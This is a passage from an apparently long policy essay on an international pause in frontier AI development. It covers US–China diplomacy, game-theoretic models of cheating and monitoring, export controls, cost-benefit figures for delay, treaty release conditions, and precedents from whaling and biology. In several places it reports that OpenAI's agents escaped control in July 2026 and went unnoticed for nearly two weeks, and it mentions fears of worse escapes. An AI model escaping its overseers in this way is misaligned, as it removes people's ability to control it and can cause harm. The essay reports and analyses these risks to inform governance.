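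The Fudan analysis concluded that a pause needs both the United States and China, which Anthropic had left unstated. Goldstein (2026) mainly criticized this omission in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, pointing out that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's analysis.

Trump and Xi had already agreed in Beijing in May to start official discussions on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first round took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

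Chinese state television had set two conditions for such talks. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the second was for Washington to show that its rules also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met the second, since it has already restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. The first is harder, and a joint conditional pause would depend on it, because the pause's trigger would have to define a genuine threat. The think tank also sees a selfish reason for Beijing to engage, because a rogue American model could cause chaos in China and threaten the Communist Party's rule.

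The September visit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text refers to AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They were due to meet once more in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

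Two wider efforts came in the same month. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes a declaration that six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments for a global framework.

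| | What the parties accepted | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| US–China summit, September | To hold talks and open an incident channel | Which incidents count and what each side must report, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines and common limits on risk |
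| US–China summit, November | Human involvement in major military decisions | How it would work, which neither side has explained, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* |
| UN call | Nothing yet; Guterres wants a framework with independent oversight within a year | Everything that governments would have to negotiate |

None of these obliges anybody to stop training a model, and none lets one country inspect another. In the game, they leave the monitoring rate at zero, or at whatever rate spies can achieve. The incident channel could still be useful after an agreement. A cheating country would not use it to report itself, but another government could use it to ask about a suspicious data centre at once. Each month saved in responding would make Gan's pause last about four months longer.

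### The temptation under each instrument

A moratorium's end date limits what a cheat can gain. Once the time left is shorter than the catch-up time, a secret project cannot overtake the leader before everyone restarts. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive at month 18.9, when a follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. By those figures, a moratorium of up to about 26 months would hold throughout, ignoring any gain from narrowing the gap without closing it. A 36-month moratorium would be vulnerable to cheating between months 18.9 and 31.8. The end date also encourages lawful preparation for the restart, as the Soviet Union showed in 1961.

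While compute keeps growing, the response window shrinks towards zero, and Gan proves that cooperation must eventually fail if nothing else changes. A ban has no end date, so it cannot expire before that happens. Governments that wanted a lasting ban would therefore have to freeze the number of chips, keep making monitoring cheaper or punish cheating with something harsher than resuming the race.

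If punishment left a cheat who was caught with 0 instead of 1.0, the same calculation would give a critical window of about 4.4 months instead of 6.89, and cooperation would last past the second year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on such penalties, though nuclear powers have less reason to fear them.

A conditional pause gives governments the strongest temptation to cheat because it starts late. At full speed, AI covers the second half of Gan's scale in three months. If the pause is triggered at the halfway point, a leader that cheated could finish in three months or less, which is under half the critical window. The same project would need up to 18 months if the pause began at the start of the scale.

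The leader will also usually reach the trigger first. If the rule stops only the country whose model crossed the line, the follower may lawfully keep advancing, and the leader gets the payoff of 0.6. The trigger has to stop both countries at once, so the follower must accept a test result from its rival's laboratory.

The best argument for waiting is that an alarming trigger could change the payoffs. Governments that had watched a model escape might well put the danger of advancing alone above 34 per cent, and then neither would want to cheat. But they would have to react to the event in the same way. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, Bessent was still saying that China would not pause.

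### What export controls do

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. In Gan's model, such controls slow the follower's own research, while better security at the leader's laboratories slows diffusion. Both let the leader pause alone for longer.

| Measure against the follower | Months it needs to catch up | Chance of catastrophe after the leader's longest safe pause |
|---|---|---|
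| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Halve the growth of its research capacity | 13.3 | 24% |
| Cut its own research speed by a quarter | 13.5 | 24% |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 | 18% |

These figures use the rule that the first arrival ends the danger, and they leave out the cost of the measures. They suggest that protecting methods from theft would gain more time than restricting chips, because the follower in this example gets most of its knowledge from the leader.

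Controls may also change how the follower makes progress. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said, according to AsiaOne, that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own. Chinese commentators say that further curbs will push their companies towards self-sufficiency, Asia Times (2026) reported. A self-sufficient follower would rely less on diffusion. If that halved diffusion's share of the follower's progress without slowing its overall progress, cooperation would end at month 2.5.

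Controls can also weaken an agreement by giving the follower less to gain from it. If they raised the leader's expected share of control in a race from 50 to 55 per cent, the critical window would grow by about two months, to 8.94 months. That is more than the 1.3 to 1.5 months that the two chip measures add to the follower's catch-up time. Washington might do better to ease the controls somewhat in exchange for inspections, though every chip sold would also make the follower faster.

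## When to stop and when to resume under scientific uncertainty

Even a pause that everyone obeys can begin too late or end too early. In Gan's main example, two governments can keep up a pause for about 19 months before monitoring costs more than it is worth, so they would have to choose when to start it without proof that AI will cause a catastrophe. Later they would have to decide whether to resume development without proof that it won't.

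### Stopping before anyone has proved the danger

People who want to stop early reason roughly as follows:

1. Humanity might never recover from some failures, such as losing control of an AI system far more capable than its makers.
2. Clear evidence of the danger may appear only once the failure has begun.
3. Making such systems safe takes time, probably more than developers will have at full speed.
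4. An unnecessary stop costs much less than a catastrophe, and governments can lift it.

Carlsmith's basic reason for restraint is also the need for time. The 2023 essay *We're not ready* put the chance of world-transforming AI within a few years at more than 10 per cent. It argued that even decades might not be enough to prepare, because alignment needed breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. It would have supported the whole world pausing at once, but was less sure about a partial pause.

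In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) illustrates the lack of warning with a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, not knowing where the edge is. He argues that the driver must stop, because slowing to 50 km/h would not remove the danger. After Amodei announced a 14-day waiting period, Häggström decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50 for the reduced speed.

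People who would rather wait before stopping AI development reply that delaying AI has victims too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from illnesses that superintelligence might cure. Proponents of waiting also argue that researchers cannot test methods of control on systems that do not exist yet, so they may waste the time that an early stop gives them. Governments may also be able to stop only once, because public support fades and agreements weaken as compute grows. In that case, it would be better to wait until warning signs appear.

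Both sides can accept that some failures would be permanent, but they disagree about whether a warning will come in time. There have been warnings so far, and OpenAI's runaway agents did little lasting harm in July 2026. But these warnings came from accidents, not from capability tests, which can miss a dangerous ability. Amodei feared that a far more damaging escape could be possible within six to twelve months, and governments spent longer than that arguing over just the number of nuclear inspections. Waiting for a clear sign is therefore reasonable only if the inspectors, legal text and monitoring equipment are ready before it appears, and they are not ready at the end of 2026.

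### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world, and could not deceive people or attack computers to any significant degree. He writes that studying them to learn about the risks of stronger AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, by contrast.

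The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, doubts that much has changed. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that humans are still here three years after the open letter, and that American unemployment is only 4.3 per cent. Human survival is weak evidence, because someone who in 2023 saw a 5 per cent chance of disaster by 2026 would have expected it just as someone who saw no chance would. The unemployment figure relates to a different fear, about jobs.

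Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers would have gained little from six months with GPT-4. A better reply to him is that much of the necessary work does not need a strong model. In 2023 engineers could have begun building data centres that rival governments can inspect, and diplomats could have drafted a treaty. But no one had to stop training to build inspection tools, and governments that neglected them while AI advanced might have neglected them during a pause too.

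Others accept Amodei's account of 2023 but think he asks for too little now. Lifland wants an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China's government still seemed determined to race after hard negotiation, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. This condition for ending the pause does not depend on whether AI has become safe.

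Amodei says in his second essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That puts the burden of proof on those who say it cannot, and Anthropic would judge whether they had met it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that careful work will make AI turn out well.

### What a year of delay costs and buys

A rough calculation shows what the two sides would have to establish. Suppose superintelligence is ready to launch, and a government can launch it now or pause for a year to make it safer. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during that year. Assume that a successful launch would have saved all of them, which favours launching now as much as possible, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone, about 8.2 billion people.

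Let p be the chance of catastrophe if the launch goes ahead now, and r the proportion of that risk that a year's work removes. The stop saves more lives than it costs if

p × r × 8,200 million > 62 million, so p × r > 0.76 per cent.

Stopping for a year must therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by at least about three quarters of a percentage point to save lives on balance. The table shows the expected lives saved by stopping, in millions, after subtracting the 62 million.

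| Chance of catastrophe now | The year raises the risk by a tenth | The year cuts the risk by a tenth | The year cuts the risk by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −70 | −54 | −21 |
| 5% | −103 | −21 | +143 |
| 10% | −144 | +20 | +348 |
| 50% | −472 | +348 | +1,988 |

A one-year pause isn't worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, even if the year is very productive, but at 50 per cent it need only remove one sixty-sixth of the risk to be justified. Between these, the answer depends mostly on what people do with the time. A pause that leaves a more reckless rival in front or builds up a large compute overhang raises the risk.

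The assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths at once is far too generous, because new treatments take years to test and reach patients. If a launch would save only a tenth of the people who would otherwise die that year, a one-year delay need only lower the risk by 0.076 percentage points to be justified. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and anyone who counts the people who would never be born should accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

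*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) deliberately considers only what would be best for people alive now. In its basic model, a successful launch raises their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases their life expectancy on average as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent. When delay can make the launch safer, the best waiting time depends on the initial risk and on the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

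| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is shorter when safety work is very fast, because the work finishes soon, and often also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

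These short delays depend heavily on the model's simplifying assumption that everyone has the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year before the launch. By Bostrom's own count of daily deaths, the real figure is about 0.76 per cent, because most people alive are young and will die decades from now. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and a tenth of the risk removed each year, putting 0.76 per cent into the same equation lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The best delay would be somewhat shorter than that, since the death rate rises as today's population ages, but in this case it would still be long.

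Bostrom prefers to reach human-level AI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive just after such a system exists, when researchers can examine it directly. This resembles Amodei's reason for slowing down now and not in 2023. Bostrom's strategy also requires a developer to keep a finished and very valuable system secure while competitors catch up. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström considers Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

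### How comparable treaties end

Anyone who drafts a stop must also decide at the start how it could end. The eight treaties Finke surveyed offer little help, because they have rules for withdrawing but no test of success. The table shows five of the treaties.

| Treaty | Planned length | Notice needed to leave | Who gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan, in 1934 |
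| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States, which left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |

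Under the naval treaty, one government's notice ended the limits for everyone. Under the other four, the remaining members can continue if one leaves, except that the missile treaty had only two parties and could not continue without both. The arms treaties from 1968 onwards require a departing state to cite extraordinary events that have jeopardised its supreme interests, but each state judges this for itself. North Korea's second withdrawal is still disputed because many other members do not recognise it.

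These treaties understandably lack a test of success, since their drafters did not expect nuclear weapons or anthrax to become safe one day. Most proposals to stop AI assume that development will eventually resume, so they need such a test, which arms control treaties have rarely required.

The ozone treaties are a partial exception. In 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them mainly to research, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals. Finke borrows this two-step approach but argues that AI moves too fast for governments to postpone the limits, so they should impose the limits first and write the release conditions later.

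### Finke's four criteria

Finke judges a release condition by four criteria, which he ranks in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** whether meeting the condition means that the risks really have fallen, even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether each government keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
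- **Precedent:** whether something similar has worked in earlier agreements.

The order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect AI to bring large economic benefits. He thinks governments that feared AI more would care less about sovereignty and precedent, much as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted intrusive inspections.

| Release condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
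|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

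Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It is the only condition that Finke rates high on his most important criterion, and also the hardest to write down. One version would require that well-paid testers fail to make a model produce dangerous answers. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test questions. When its developers opened it to the public as a challenge, several people found one within five days, so a government that had lifted a limit after the private test would soon have regretted it.

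His high rating for verifying an absence of incidents seems too generous. Companies usually discover incidents themselves and decide how much to publish, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its agents' escape. Finke also points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. Worse, a quiet period under a compute limit is weak evidence about the stronger models that the limit prevents.

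Finke recommends a five-year compute limit that the parties may extend by two years, with conditions to be written later. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. A party could leave early only if extraordinary events justified it, and would have to give four months' notice, which is shorter than in about 70 per cent of 86 agreements he consulted. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI.

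Requiring the parties to approve the conditions protects them from an organisation that is too lax or too strict, but it gives an advantage to the government that most wants to resume. That government can reject every draft, refuse the extension and wait for the limit to expire, without showing that AI has become safe. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the conditions, which would help only if the subset excluded the most impatient government. Five years is much longer than cooperation lasts in Gan's example, so the limit would need a freeze on chips or much cheaper monitoring to last until the conditions were ready.

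### Who decides that scientists agree?

Both the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty make scientific consensus a condition for resuming. Finke imagines a council of experts, which would need a precise question, such as how likely human extinction is over 25 years with and without the limits. But governments might care more about unemployment than the experts do, or tolerate more risk, and would then resent being bound by the answer.

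Somebody must also choose the experts. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 30 work for AI companies and would vote yes regardless of the evidence, ten would vote no regardless, and 60 would follow the evidence. Real researchers are less predictable, and many company employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, but the example shows how much the result can depend on who may vote.

| Agreement required | Share of the sixty who must say yes if all 100 vote | If company employees may not vote |
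|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% |
| 90% | 100% | Impossible |

With a 60 per cent threshold, development could resume while half of the researchers who follow the evidence were still unconvinced. With a 90 per cent threshold that excluded company employees, ten committed opponents could block it forever. Excluding employees is also difficult because independence is hard to define in this field. Karpf expects that an outside evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there.

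Testing may not settle the disagreement either. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10 per cent risk would pass three such tests in a row 73 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk would do so 51 per cent of the time, so two honest experts could see three passes and still disagree about which risk was right. In his model, the best policy is to launch sooner if tests keep going well and wait longer if they don't, rather than set a fixed date.

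The statement also asks for "strong public buy-in", but people have different interests even when they agree about the evidence. Bostrom notes that old, sick or poor people have more reason to accept an early launch than young, comfortable people. The result of a national vote could therefore depend on the voters' ages.

It is easier to agree on a specific safeguard than to agree that AI is safe. Biologists resumed recombinant DNA work after agreeing on containment, and loosened the rules later as evidence about the hazard came in. An AI council could similarly approve one step at a time, for example a higher compute threshold for developers that had passed a particular security test. It would still be judging systems somewhat stronger than any its members had studied.

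### Whaling: a review that never ended the moratorium

In 1982, member governments of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Many whale populations had collapsed, and scientists were unsure how many animals remained. The commission agreed to reassess the effects by 1990 and to consider new catch limits. It did not specify what finding would require it to allow commercial whaling again.

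The commission's scientists designed a procedure for setting cautious catch limits and used simulations to check that it would protect whales even if the population estimates were badly wrong. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt it, and Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in protest. The commission endorsed the procedure in principle a year later, but members then argued for more than a decade about inspection and other rules and never put it into effect. By then many governments opposed commercial whaling whatever the state of the whale populations.

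The voting rule made their opposition decisive. Changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the votes cast for and against. The moratorium passed in 1982 with one vote to spare, and the same rule then made it hard to lift. Japan's 2018 proposal to allow commercial whaling again needed 51 votes and got 27, with 41 against.

Governments that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the moratorium. The whaling convention lets a member exempt itself from a decision by objecting within a set period. Norway objected in 1982 and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure, then killed whales under scientific research permits. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for the purposes of scientific research. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation and resumed commercial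 hunting in 2006. Japan left in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters.

Opponents of whaling see this as a success, since a supposedly temporary measure has restrained most of the world for forty years. The same history would worry a government asked to join a temporary AI moratorium, because its partners might come to value the moratorium for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, and refuse to lift it after the safety problem was solved. Departures would also matter much more, because a leading AI country that left might endanger the members that stopped, which Norwegian whalers do not.

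### Heritable genome editing: a fixed term that nobody adopted

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, making changes they could pass on to their children. Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* the following March for a moratorium on using edited sperm, eggs or embryos to make babies, but not on laboratory research. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years, during which no country would allow such births.

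"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing" (2019) sets out a more careful plan for ending a moratorium than the whaling commission had. After a fixed period, a country could allow a particular use once it had announced its intention, consulted internationally for perhaps two years, assessed the case openly and found broad agreement among its own people. No foreign government would have a veto, which avoids deadlock but lets one country go ahead while others object. Patients would bear most of the medical risk of a mistake in genome editing, whereas a mistake with superintelligence could harm people everywhere.

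Other scientists preferred to set standards for a first trial without a moratorium, and no international agreement followed. The proposed five-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing would have ended in March 2024, when the practice was still too dangerous to use. In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy asked for a new ten-year moratorium. The original term had been a guess about how long the science and the public debate would take, and it was too short.

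The United States created a renewable moratorium on trials with edited embryos almost by accident. Since 2015, Congress has repeatedly added a clause to its spending laws that prevents the drug regulator from considering such trials. The clause expires with each spending law, so its supporters must get it renewed every time. So far they have done so easily, because few voters want edited babies and no large industry depends on them.

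### Mirror-image bacteria: no creation without evidence of safety

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror-image bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could spread through people, animals and plants, because immune systems might fail to recognise it and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. They thought nobody should create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and asked funders not to support attempts.

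The scientists' call not to build mirror bacteria comes closest to the argument for stopping before anyone has proved the danger. No mirror bacterium exists, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade to build one, so the evidence of danger was theoretical. They set no date for resuming and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go ahead. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

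The scientists had little to lose commercially. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists wanted that work to continue. The harder decision is how close researchers should be allowed to come to building a living mirror-image cell. A mirror-image ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, would make useful molecules much cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building such a cell.

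Researchers can gather some of the missing evidence without crossing the line, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce. AI researchers can experiment on existing models, but this evidence is weaker because later models may behave differently. They also have much less time than the biologists did in 2024, because companies already earn billions from general-purpose models and the next generation is months away.
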